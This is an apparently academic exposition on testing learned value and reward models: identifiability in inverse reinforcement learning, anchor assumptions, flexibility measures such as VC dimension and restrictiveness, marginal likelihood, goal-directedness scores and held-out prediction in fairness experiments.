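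Some checks on a linear model are also guaranteed to succeed. Rawat and Rust show that the standard way of fitting one makes its expected feature totals equal the observed totals. In the ultimatum game, for example, the money-only model is badly wrong about low offers, yet it predicts the responder's average earnings almost exactly. That agreement is no evidence for the model, because the fitting procedure forced it. A better check uses quantities that the procedure didn't match, such as the acceptance rate for each offer.

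When the linear form is wrong, the estimated weights depend on how often each situation occurred. With all five offers equally frequent, the estimated worth of a unit of money was about 0.34. For the same responder, the estimate would have been about 1 if he had faced only offers of 5, and about −3 if he had faced only offers of 1. Adding a feature that corrects the form may therefore change all the other weights, so a modeller should estimate them again together instead of adding a moral term to an existing estimate.

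### Sharing parameters across people and tasks

Suppose 100 people each play two games, and we measure one number per player in each game, such as the smallest share of the money the player will accept. If each person may have a different parameter in each game, 200 parameters fit the 200 numbers exactly and there is nothing to test. If each person keeps the same parameter in both games, there are only 100 parameters, which leaves 100 restrictions that the data could violate. If everyone shares one parameter but it may differ between the games, there are two parameters and 198 restrictions.

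The version with 100 restrictions allows people to have different values but requires each person's values to stay the same from game to game, which is the assumption that Blanco and her co-authors tested for inequity aversion. The version with 198 restrictions requires everyone to have the same values within each game but allows those values to change between games.

A model that wrongly assumes everyone has the same reward can still pass a test on new people. If half of a population accepts an offer 88 per cent of the time and the other half 12 per cent of the time, the model infers that everyone is indifferent and predicts 50 per cent acceptance. A new sample from the same population will match that prediction, even though nobody in it is indifferent.

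Repeated choices by the same person reveal the error. Tran and colleagues note that lasting differences between travellers make each person's trips resemble one another. In the example, the shared model predicts that a person's two answers will match 50 per cent of the time, but they match 79 per cent of the time.

### Assumptions that only choose between equivalent rewards

Economists often obtain a unique reward by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. They call it the anchor action and usually set its reward to zero. Writing a₀ for this action, we can rearrange the softmax equations to get

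V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − σ ln π(a₀ | s).

There is one equation and one unknown value for each state, and the system always has exactly one solution. These values determine the rewards of the other actions. This works for any policy with no zero probabilities, so the assumption selects one reward from those that fit without excluding any behaviour in a single environment.

Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". At the open door, if the modeller correctly sets the reward for staying to 0 but also sets the reward in B to 0, when it is really 1, the reward for moving has to be 9 instead of its true value of 0. The model still reproduces the 61 per cent chance of moving, but it predicts that the agent will push at a locked door more than 99.9 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

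van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise the anchor to any known weighted average of the rewards in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor, and equal weights with an average of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero. They prove that exactly one reward fits the behaviour and has the required average, whatever the modeller says that average is. Behaviour in that environment therefore can't show which average is right.

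An anchor sometimes has a good independent justification. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction. A reader can leave the story for good, and the researchers set the reward for leaving to zero at every point. This is reasonable if leaving feels the same after any chapter. But suppose readers hate to stop at a cliffhanger, so their reward for leaving there is −2. With γ at 0.9, the model overstates the reward for reading on from the cliffhanger by 2 and understates the reward for the chapter leading up to it by 1.8. A publisher who used these estimates to choose which chapters to rewrite could easily pick the wrong ones.

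A second environment can make the anchor testable. The nurse's behaviour on long and short days together determines the nurse's reward up to a constant, and therefore the differences between the rewards of the three anchor actions. The modeller has already specified those differences, so the behaviour can contradict them. This adds 2 restrictions to the original 4.

A modeller can also choose between equivalent rewards by giving them different prior probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rewards after seeing the data are their prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. The data are equally probable under equivalent rewards, so no amount of data changes their odds. If a sense of duty and a fondness for walking imply the same policy, a modeller who starts out thinking duty three times as likely will still think so after a million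 of the nurse's visits.

Sparsity penalties, which favour rewards with few or small non-zero entries, have the same limitation. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's early rule, which favours rewards that sharply separate the observed policy from its rivals, amounts to a prior for sparse rewards. At the open door, three rewards with a single non-zero entry fit perfectly: 1 for each step in B, −0.9 for staying, or 9 for moving. Minimising the sum of absolute values selects the −0.9 reward for staying. Under that reward, the agent would push at a locked door 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the true reward, which is just as sparse. A strong penalty can also favour a smaller reward over a better fit, and the estimate may then fail to reproduce even the observed behaviour.

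### Deriving some values from others

The constraints so far limit the form of the reward. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes a limit on its content, based on the idea that people value many things only because of what they lead to. The proposal aims to solve the problem that people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can reveal. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, for example, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it threatens other things that people value, such as health.

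In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the other outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is what the outcome o is worth in itself. The impact on x is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the expected value if o doesn't happen. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose flu has a value of −50 for her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 10 per cent. If vaccination has no worth in itself, its value to her is 50 × 0.10 = 5. If she learns that she is already immune, its value should fall to zero.

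That prediction could fail only because we assumed that vaccination is worth nothing in itself. If the modeller may choose r(o) freely for every outcome, they can set it to make up any difference between Miriam's actual values and the ones the formula derives. The proposal therefore needs a short list of things that people value for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that people compute expected values. This supports the idea that people derive some values from others, but not the idea that the list is short.

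He also complains that inverse reinforcement learning would treat being vaccinated as rewarding, because utility functions can't represent why someone values something. This is too strong as a general criticism. A Markov decision process that includes flu as a later state can represent Miriam's reason by giving a negative reward to flu and none to vaccination. But potential shaping can move the value of avoiding flu into the reward for vaccination, so her behaviour in one environment won't show which description is right. A limit on which outcomes have worth in themselves can decide between the two descriptions.

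The constraint has clear consequences for moral terms. If Anna values honesty only because lies make customers trust her less, she should be willing to lie when nobody could find out. If she still refuses, either she values honesty at least partly for its own sake or she doesn't believe the lie would stay secret.

In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he thinks the can contains tuna. Prior knowledge that Ben hates anchovies favours the second explanation. But a modeller who can adjust beliefs as freely as values can reconcile any derived value with any observation, so the constraint works best when someone has measured the beliefs separately.

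### Why the term has to come before the data

A modeller who adds a moral term after seeing the test data can nearly always make the model pass. If the nurse's behaviour violates all four restrictions, adding four suitable duty parameters will remove every violation. The result is the same as if those parameters had been in the model from the start, so any count of the model's parameters has to include them.

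Trying many terms has a similar effect, even if none has adjustable parameters. Suppose a false term has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A modeller who tries 20 such terms, with independent chances of passing, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. Reporting only the terms that pass makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

The modeller has to name the reward term and also specify which facts it depends on, how those facts combine, which parameters may vary between people, and what counts as a new situation. Old data can still test the term if nobody used them to choose it.

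### When a prediction fails

A failed test shows that something in the value model is wrong, but not which part. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The error may be in the reward, the planner, the agent's beliefs, or the modeller's record of what the agent could do.

Suppose 88 per cent of a large group of people like Miriam get vaccinated each year. The modeller knows that the inconvenience of an appointment lowers their utility by 3, and that they believe the vaccine cuts their risk of flu from 20 to 10 per cent. The 88 per cent rate corresponds to log-odds of 2, which implies that flu lowers their utility by 50. Next year the clinic switches to a vaccine that cuts the risk only to 15 per cent but protects other people just as much as the old one did. The model predicts log-odds of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, or a vaccination rate of 38 per cent, but the rate stays at 88 per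 cent.

The reward may be wrong. Perhaps these people don't mind flu at all, but a duty to protect others is worth 5 to them, which is hard to believe but consistent with the two rates. The beliefs may be wrong instead, if nobody noticed that the vaccine had changed. Or the planner may be wrong, if people weighed the pros and cons once and now book an appointment every year out of habit. All three explanations give 88 per cent in both years, but they predict different things about what happens next.

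| Next change, with the weaker vaccine still in use | Duty to others | Outdated belief | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic moves, and inconvenience rises from 3 to 5 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| People learn that the vaccine does nothing to protect others | 5% | 88% | 88% |
| People learn how weak the vaccine is and can state the correct figure | 88% | 38% | 88% |

Each follow-up depends on its own assumptions, such as that people believe what the clinic tells them and that news about the vaccine doesn't break a habit. But the modeller can check many of these separately, and a reward becomes less credible if the modeller needs a new excuse for it after each follow-up.

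Researchers can also isolate one part of the model by assuming that they know another. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues take the reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This lets them infer what servers believe about how different serves affect their chances. If a player also enjoys hitting spectacular serves, the researchers will mistake that enjoyment for a belief that such serves win more games. Economists more often assume that beliefs match the true probabilities and infer the reward. If a player wrongly believes that spectacular serves win more games, they will mistake that belief for enjoyment.

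No follow-up test can distinguish a planner and reward from the same pair with both reversed, and choosing the simpler pair doesn't help. The modeller therefore always has to assume something about the planner, but can choose that assumption before the test and apply it to every rival explanation.

### A procedure for admitting a moral term

Suppose the modeller now wants to add the duty to protect others.

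1. **Write the term down in full.** It might equal d times the number of frail people someone will meet this winter, times the amount by which the vaccine cuts the chance of infecting each of them. The number d can't be negative, and each person has the same d every year. Tran and colleagues ask modellers of travel also to declare which actions are feasible, how they fix the scale of the reward and what they assume about the observations. The same should apply here, along with the planner and the agent's beliefs.

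2. **Count the restrictions that remain with the term included.** If there are none, the modeller needs another environment, or a narrower term, before going further. It also helps to simulate people with and without the duty, to check that the method recovers d when the duty exists and puts it near zero when it doesn't.

3. **Choose a test on which the rivals disagree.** The rivals should include the same model without the term, as well as habit and mistaken beliefs. Tran and colleagues point out that held-out trips test prediction only for the population, network and actions in the data, while a change of domain tests whether a model transfers. To find out whether a method has recovered the reward, they recommend interventions or data whose true parameters are known. For the duty, a suitable intervention is a vaccine that protects only the person who takes it. The modeller should write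 down each model's predicted rate, and how large an error would count as failure, before anyone is offered it.

4. **Measure what else could explain a failure.** People can say beforehand how well they think each vaccine works, and the modeller can test the planner on choices where the rewards are not in dispute.

5. **Run the test and keep to the decision.** If the prediction fails and the checks in the previous step find no other fault, the term goes. A modeller may propose a revised version, but it is a new term and needs new data. If the prediction succeeds and the rivals fail, the term stays, with d fixed at its estimated value for the next test. The duty might then also explain who wears a mask on a crowded bus, and the modeller should predict that from the same d before looking at who does.

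## How can the flexibility of a value model be measured?

Two models can leave the same number of restrictions even though one comes close to fitting almost any behaviour and the other doesn't. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have therefore tried to measure flexibility directly. Their measures capture different things, so a model can look rigid by one and flexible by another.

### The largest sample on which a theory can't fail

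Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game never makes mistakes and answers each offer once. If he dislikes inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe, he accepts every share above a cut-off that depends on α. Either answer to a single offer below half fits this model, because a low α fits a yes and a high α fits a no. Answers to two such offers can contradict the model, since no α makes him accept 2 units out of 10 and reject 4. If the modeller gives each offer its own fairness value, every pattern of answers fits, however many offers there are.

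The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a theory is the largest number k of yes-or-no questions that can be chosen so that the theory fits all 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers. Inequity aversion has a VC dimension of 1 for offers below half, while a free fairness term has a VC dimension equal to the number of possible offers.

*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) explains the VC dimension using a theorist, Alice, and a journal editor, Bob. Alice can't tamper with her subjects' answers, but she chooses the questions, and Bob suspects that she chose questions that couldn't refute her theory. If the number of questions exceeds the VC dimension, he knows that some pattern of answers would have refuted it.

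Basu and Echenique apply this to choices between bets whose payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world, such as which candidate wins an election. In the version of expected utility theory they use, people don't mind risk as such, so a person gives each state a probability and picks the bet with the higher average payoff. The VC dimension of this theory equals the number of states, so with 10 states Bob should be satisfied by 11 questions. A theory that also left attitudes to risk open would be more flexible.

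Max-min expected utility is a looser theory, which economists use to explain why many people avoid bets with unknown odds. In this theory, a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that makes it look worst. With three or more states, the theory's VC dimension is infinite. A third theory, Choquet expected utility, falls between the two. Under this theory, it would take more than 250 questions to satisfy Bob with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20.

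The dimension is infinite for a geometric reason. With three states, each probability distribution is a point in a triangle. Alice can mark any number of points on a circle inside the triangle and, for each one, design a choice between a bet and a sure payoff so that the person's answer depends on whether their set of distributions includes that point. The set may include any selection of the points, so the answers can follow any pattern. With two states, the triangle becomes a line segment and only the two ends of the person's set matter, so the dimension is 2. An unrestricted set of probability distributions gives the modeller the same kind of freedom over beliefs that a free term gives over values. Basu and Echenique note that limiting the set's number of corners makes the dimension finite.

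If the VC dimension is finite, an analyst who sees enough choices can also predict further choices from the same source as accurately as she likes. The number of choices she needs grows in proportion to the dimension. She has no such guarantee if the dimension is infinite, so a version of the theory that fits every past choice may still predict badly.

However, a theory with infinite VC dimension can still be falsified. Someone who prefers a sure payoff of 1 to a sure payoff of 2 refutes max-min expected utility with a single answer. The VC dimension describes the questionnaire most favourable to the theory, which is what Bob has to worry about, but it is a poor guide to questionnaires designed to refute the theory.

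The philosopher Karl Popper came closer to measuring that in 1934, when he defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number of observations that can never refute it, whatever they are. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) shows how this differs from VC dimension. One example is the theory that a straight line can separate the men from the women when we plot people's heights against their weights. Its VC dimension is 3, because a line can separate any three points that aren't in a row, whatever their labels. Its Popper dimension is 2, because three points in a row refute the theory if the middle one has a different label from the other two. Popper's measure can't distinguish expected utility from max-min expected utility, because one foolish choice refutes either, so both have dimension 0.

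Popper also thought that a theory with fewer adjustable parameters is easier to falsify. Corfield and colleagues give a standard counterexample using sine waves. Suppose a responder accepts an offer of x whenever sin(bx) is positive. This rule has only one parameter, b, but for any pattern of answers to offers of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, there is a value of b that fits.

For most value models, the bigger limitation of the VC dimension is that it depends only on whether a theory fits an answer, not on how well. A softmax model gives every possible answer to an offer a nonzero probability, so no list of answers strictly refutes it, however unlikely the list is under the model. Measuring the flexibility of such models therefore requires grading how well they fit.

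### Fitting the model to random data

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, propose fitting a model to artificial data to see how well it does when there is nothing to discover. The modeller first decides which data count as possible and chooses a crude baseline prediction. A computer then draws many sets of possible data at random, and

restrictiveness = (average error of the best-fitting version of the model) / (average error of the baseline).

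A model with a restrictiveness of 0 fits everything, while one with a restrictiveness of 1 fits random data no better than the baseline does.

A second number, completeness, uses real data. It is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves:

completeness = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − smallest possible error).

Ideally a model has high values of both, which means that it fits real behaviour well and would have fitted most other behaviour badly.

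For example, suppose the responder's five acceptance rates are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the baseline is 50 per cent for every offer, and errors are measured by squared differences. A free fairness term can reproduce any five rates, so its restrictiveness is 0. If the model instead requires the rates to lie on a straight line, the line's slope and starting point can fit two of the five independent ways in which the rates vary. This removes two fifths of the squared error on average, so the line's restrictiveness is 0.6.

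But the modeller may already assume that people accept higher offers more often, and so count only rising rates as possible. Five random rates in rising order already lie fairly close to a straight line, so the restrictiveness of the same line falls to 0.08, which means that most of the behaviour it excluded was behaviour nobody expected.

In their main application, Fudenberg and colleagues use 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. In an earlier experiment, 179 people had stated the sure sum they considered as good as each lottery. Prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities, achieves 95 per cent completeness on the average answers. Disappointment aversion, in which people especially mind results that fall short of what the lottery was worth to them, achieves 27 per cent.

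Prospect theory might do better because it is closer to the truth or because it can fit nearly anything. To find out which, the researchers generated artificial answers that obeyed two rules: a lottery is worth an amount between its two prizes, and improving a lottery raises its value. The table gives the results, along with those for two models of how people play unfamiliar games and two models of how many households in Indian villages took out small loans.

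| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Lotteries: disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Games: players assume that opponents choose at random | 1 | 0.970 | 0.727 |
| Games: players differ in how far ahead they reason | 2 | 0.971 | 0.729 |
| Loans: how central the village leaders are in the social network | 1 | 0.976 | 0.258 |
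| Loans: detailed model of how news spreads | 4 | 0.933 | 0.066 |

Prospect theory's 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the theory would have fitted most data that obey the two rules fairly well. Disappointment aversion excludes more, but apparently it excludes behaviour that people actually show. The loan results show that a detailed story is not enough reason to trust a model, since the model of spreading news is both more flexible and less accurate than a regression on one number.

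These comparisons can also show whether an extra parameter is worth adding. A version of prospect theory with one parameter, which describes how much people exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones, is both more restrictive and more complete than disappointment aversion. Adding a second parameter that raises or lowers all the distorted probabilities makes the theory much more flexible but improves its fit only slightly. A modeller could check a proposed fairness term in the same way. If the term greatly reduces restrictiveness but hardly raises completeness, it mainly adds flexibility.

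For ordinary regressions, restrictiveness is little more than a parameter count. The 43 villages' take-up rates can vary around their average in 42 independent ways, and each regressor accounts for one of them. A regression with a single regressor therefore has a restrictiveness of 41/42, or 0.976, as the table shows. The measure is more useful for models whose flexibility isn't obvious from their formulas.

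Fairness terms are a good example. In *Sharing with the powerless third*, Schwaninger (2022) had pairs of people bargain over how to divide 72 points between themselves and a third person who had no say. He compared three fairness models, each with one parameter per bargainer, by fitting them to 1,000 artificial sessions. Restrictiveness was 0.46 for a model that allows the third person to receive only nothing or an equal share, 0.31 for Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and 0.26 for a model in which the dislike of inequality grows with the square of the gap. The squared model can explain more kinds of generosity than the other two, so explaining any particular kind is weaker evidence for it.

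Restrictiveness depends on the situations used to measure it as well as on the model. Prospect theory scores 0.28 on lotteries with two prizes, 0.57 on a set with three and 0.83 on a set with six. *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extends the method from a fixed list of situations to a continuous range by drawing random curves instead of a few random numbers. Over all two-prize lotteries, prospect theory's restrictiveness rises from 0.28 to 0.56 because the same three parameters have to fit far more cases.

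They also apply the method to structural models, which describe how people's choices arise, not just how outcomes vary with circumstances. One application uses data on breakfast cereals. The simplest model is a softmax choice between products. One elaboration allows for similarities between products, and another for differences in taste between shoppers. The restrictiveness of all three models is low, between 0.11 and 0.15, when the researchers treat prices as given. But shops may charge more for cereals that are popular for reasons the researchers can't see. Economists therefore use instruments, which are variables that affect the price but that they assume are unrelated to those reasons. Adding this assumption raises the restrictiveness to between 0.68 and 0.76. Most of the restrictiveness therefore comes from an assumption about unobserved causes rather than from the form of the shoppers'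 reward function.

The result also depends on how the modeller measures error. Ellis and Neff showed in 2025 that one common error measure for yes-or-no predictions makes every model with a finite VC dimension look fully restrictive when the range of situations is unlimited. Fudenberg and colleagues reply that this is a fault of that measure, and that modellers should choose one with a clear meaning in their application. That advice is sensible, but a modeller could still choose the measure after seeing which result it gives.

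### Averaging over everything the model allows

Restrictiveness and completeness are separate numbers, so someone still has to decide how much flexibility to accept for a better fit. The marginal likelihood combines fit and flexibility in one number. It is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over the parameter values the model allows, using weights (the prior) that the modeller sets in advance. A flexible model fits the data very well for a few parameter values and badly for most, so its average is low.

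Suppose the responder gets ten offers of each size and accepts 0, 3, 7, 10 and 10 of them, from the lowest offer to the highest. A free fairness term fits best if it sets the acceptance rates to exactly 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1. The probability of this exact record of answers is then

0.3³ × 0.7⁷ × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁶,

or 4,900 in a billion. Inequity aversion with α fixed at 0.5 gives the record a probability of 1,700 in a billion. By best fit, the free term wins by a factor of about three.

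To find the free term's marginal likelihood, suppose that every acceptance rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, separately for each offer. If the responder accepts an offer k times out of n, the average probability of that record is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. This equals 1/11 for 0 or 10 acceptances out of 10, and 1/1,320 for 3 or 7. Multiplying the results for the five offers gives about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. By this measure, inequity aversion does about 3,900 times better than the free term.

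The free term gives the ten rejections a lower probability because it has to learn each rejection rate from the data. Before the first offer of 1 unit, it gives rejection a probability of 1/2. After one rejection the probability rises to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth offer. The product of these ten probabilities is 1/11. Inequity aversion gives rejection a probability of 0.953 from the start, and the product over ten offers is 0.62.

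This comparison favours inequity aversion, because it assumes that the modeller knew α in advance. The next table shows what happens with other priors.

| Model and prior | Average probability of the record, in billionths | Compared with the free term, all rates equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, α = 0.5 | 1,700 | 3,900 times |
| Inequity aversion, four types of people from 1999 | 500 | 1,200 times |
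| Inequity aversion, any α from 0 to 1 equally likely | 380 | 880 times |
| Inequity aversion, any α from 0 to 4 equally likely | 95 | 220 times |
| Inequity aversion, any α from 0 to 100 equally likely | 3.8 | 9 times |
| Free term, any reward from −10 to 10 equally likely | 1.8 | 4 times |
| Free term, all rates equally likely | 0.43 | 1 |

Only values of α near 0.5 fit this responder, so spreading the prior over a wider range gives them less weight. If α could be anything from 0 to about 880, the advantage would disappear, even with the same formula and data. The free term's score also depends on its prior. Treating all rewards from −10 to 10 for accepting as equally likely, instead of all acceptance rates, raises the score fourfold, because that prior puts more weight on acceptance rates near 0 and 1.

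The prior therefore constrains the model. A modeller could keep the free term but put nearly all the prior weight on the five rates that inequity aversion predicts, and the model would then score almost the same 1,700. If the modeller instead saw the observed frequencies first and put the weight on them, the model would score close to 4,900 and appear to beat inequity aversion. The modeller has to fix the prior, like the fairness term, before seeing the data.

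More trials make the choice of prior less important. If the responder's true rates don't follow the formula, the penalty for misfit grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the penalty for learning five free rates grows much more slowly, so the model with the free term eventually scores better. But more trials can't distinguish inequity aversion from the explanation that anger distorts the responder's choices, which also scores 1,700.

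*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses a related comparison to measure whether a policy seems to pursue any goal. Its score is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. Since these probabilities are hard to calculate, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart in small artificial environments. The most useful feature was whether the policy ever chose to stay in the same state, which reward-pursuing policies did less often.

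The result again depends on which reward functions are likely. Suppose an agent makes a single decision in each state, and the random reward gives every action an independent number from the same distribution. Every action is then equally likely to be the best, so both methods produce every policy equally often. Every policy therefore scores 1, and we can't learn anything about an agent from its score.

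### How well does a goal predict what the agent does?

The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how well the pursuit of a given utility function predicts a policy. At each level of competence, the model agent follows the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these are the softmax policies q(a | s), with the action's expected utility U(s, a) in place of Q(s, a) and a number β in place of 1/σ. The method chooses the β that predicts the agent's behaviour best. With k available actions, the score is

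average of ln q(a | s) + ln k.

The ln k subtracts what an observer could achieve by guessing, so a useless utility function scores 0.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal chances, and goes one way. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best softmax policy for a mouse that wants cheese also goes there 80 per cent of the time, so the score is

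0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two actions.

A second mouse goes right 80 per cent of the time, wherever the cheese is. It reaches the cheese on half of its trips, so a desire for cheese predicts its movements no better than a coin toss, and it scores 0 for wanting cheese. But a utility function that rewards going right predicts the second mouse's movements as well as the desire for cheese predicted the first's, so if any utility function is allowed, the second mouse also scores 0.19.

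The same thing happens for every agent that makes a single decision. If U is the log-probability reward, ln π(a | s), and β is 1, then q equals the agent's actual policy π. No other prediction can do better, because the average of ln q(a | s) is highest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. With no limit on the utility function, the score is therefore always

ln k − H,

where H is the entropy of the agent's action, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), averaged over the states. The entropy is 0 if the action is certain and ln k if all k actions are equally likely. So the score measures only how predictable the agent is. A mouse that always goes right gets the full 0.69, as does one that always runs away from the cheese.

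If the five offers are equally common, a desire for money scores about 0.13 for the responder in the original table. Inequity aversion with α = 0.5 and a free fairness term both score 0.38, the highest score any utility function can reach for him. If the same five rates had gone with the offers in a different order, the free term would still have scored 0.38, but inequity aversion would have scored less.

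*Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the trivial result by restricting the utility function to chosen variables that exclude the agent's own actions. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse either wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care. The second mouse then scores 0 again. The paper also mentions an alternative, which is to penalise complicated utility functions.

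The result depends heavily on the choice of variables, though. If the list includes where the mouse ends up, being on the right becomes a permissible goal, and the figure for the second mouse returns to 0.19. Excluding actions would also exclude moral rules about what a person does, such as Anna's rule against lying.

A flexible class of goals can also mislead when the goals don't refer to the agent's actions. In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. The researchers enlarged the area from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. As the area grew, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies did well by luck. But when a neural network could choose any utility function over the squares, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those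 squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. Treating the best-scoring utility function as the agent's goal would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the agent valued only the nearest goal squares, when it valued the others just as much.

The score also covers only the situations the agent gets into. Two policies that differ in one early choice may lead to different parts of an environment and so get very different scores. A utility function may also predict an agent well in familiar situations only because it happens to match what the agent wants there. If the cheese had always been on the right, no score could have shown which of the two mice wanted it.

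## How well do learned value models predict behaviour in new situations?

Only new behaviour can show whether a value model's predictions are right, however rigid the model is. In a fair test, the modeller estimates the reward from one set of situations, fixes it, and then predicts what people do in another set. The modeller should compare the accuracy of those predictions with three benchmarks: a model that copies the behaviour already observed, a model that rewards only self-interest, and the highest accuracy any model could reach.

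Suppose we predict whether the responder in the ultimatum game will accept each of his next offers, with the five possible offers equally common. If we always predict the more likely answer, we are right 87 per cent of the time. No model can do better, because the remaining errors come from randomness in his answers. A model that rewards only money predicts that he always accepts, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A fairness model that is right 85 per cent of the time therefore closes about 93 per cent of the gap between the money-only model and the best possible score.

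A list of his past acceptance rates scores 87 per cent without any reward function, so the fairness model has to be tested where copying those rates is harder, such as on an offer of 4 out of 20. Copying gives two different predictions for that offer, depending on whether we match it to past offers by number of units or by share, and inequity aversion gives a third.

Rawat and Rust note that a model that copies past behaviour, without inferring preferences, can predict the effect of a new policy if past records contain enough variation in that policy. An inferred reward is most useful when the change has no precedent, but in those cases there are usually no data to check its predictions against.

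With real people, we can estimate the best possible score by asking the same yes-or-no questions twice. If someone gives their more likely answer with probability p each time, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 82 per cent implies that p is 0.9, so no model could predict more than 90 per cent of the answers. This assumes that p is about the same for every question and that people don't answer from memory the second time.

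### Serving one drink to two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, tested a learned fairness model on choices it had not been fitted to. They asked 173 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to imagine a hotel manager who serves one drink to a room with two guests. For each of 20 sets of four drinks, participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each drink and picked one. The table shows one set.

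| Drink | Enjoyment of the less happy guest | Enjoyment of the happier guest | Total | Best by which standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Equality |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | The worse-off guest |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | Total enjoyment |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | The highest single enjoyment |

The reward for a drink was a weighted sum of its scores on these four standards, and the model chose drinks by softmax. In the standard version of the task, concern for the worse-off guest best described 83 per cent of participants.

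For the held-out test, Gates and colleagues estimated weights from half of the participants and half of the sets, then used the average weights to predict what the other participants chose from the other sets. The table compares these predictions with ones that used each participant's own weights, fitted to the same choices being predicted.

| Version of the task | Accuracy for new people and new sets | Accuracy with each person's own weights |
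|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Robot manager | 66.4% | 70.1% |
| Robot manager, guests are friends | 71.3% | 70.9% |
| Robot manager, guests are strangers | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Participant is one of the guests, but doesn't know which | 59.5% | 78.2% |

The model predicted much better than random guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. The four standards made the reward specific by limiting it to a few fixed calculations on the numbers in the table.

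The large gap in the last row probably arises because participants disagreed more, so their average predicts each of them poorly. Concern for the worse-off guest still best described 48 per cent of participants, but the highest single enjoyment best described 27 per cent and total enjoyment 18 per cent.

Chance, at 25 per cent, is a weak benchmark because the same drink was often best by several standards. A rule of always choosing the largest total might also have scored well above chance. Gates and colleagues do not report that rule's held-out accuracy or an estimate of the best possible score. Self-interest does not predict any particular choice in the first four versions, because the participant gets no drink.

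Some of the sets were well suited to separating the rival standards. In four of them, total enjoyment was the same for every drink, and in another four, the less happy guest's enjoyment was the same for every drink. Someone who cared only about the less happy guest would be indifferent between the drinks in the second four, so any pattern in people's choices there must come from something else. Accuracy for each type of set would therefore be more informative about people's values than the overall figure.

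The estimated weights are less reliable than the predictions. Gates and colleagues scaled each standard so that the best drink in a set scored 1, required the weights to add up to 1, and included no separate parameter for noise. The log-odds of one drink against another therefore cannot exceed 1, and the model never gives any of four drinks a probability above 48 per cent. In the standard version, people chose the drink the model rated most likely 73 per cent of the time, so their choices were far more consistent than the formula allows.

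Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can hide a concern that someone has. Suppose a person gives the worse-off guest a weight of 3 and total enjoyment a weight of 3, and chooses many times from the drinks in the first table. The best-fitting weights that add up to 1 are 1 for the worse-off guest and 0 for everything else. Gates and colleagues got this result when they fitted a single set of weights to everyone in the standard version. People who care only about the worse-off guest could produce it, but so could people who also care about the total. Allowing the weights to add up to any number would help to distinguish them.

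In a second experiment, another 45 people served two or three drinks in a row from the same set, so the reward could apply to each round or to the final totals. Suppose someone serves two rounds, choosing each time among drinks worth 8 and 2, 3 and 7, or 4 and 4 to the two guests. If they protect the worse-off guest in each round, they serve the third drink twice, which leaves both guests with 8. To protect whoever is worse off at the end, they would instead serve each of the first two drinks once, which leaves the guests with 11 and 9.

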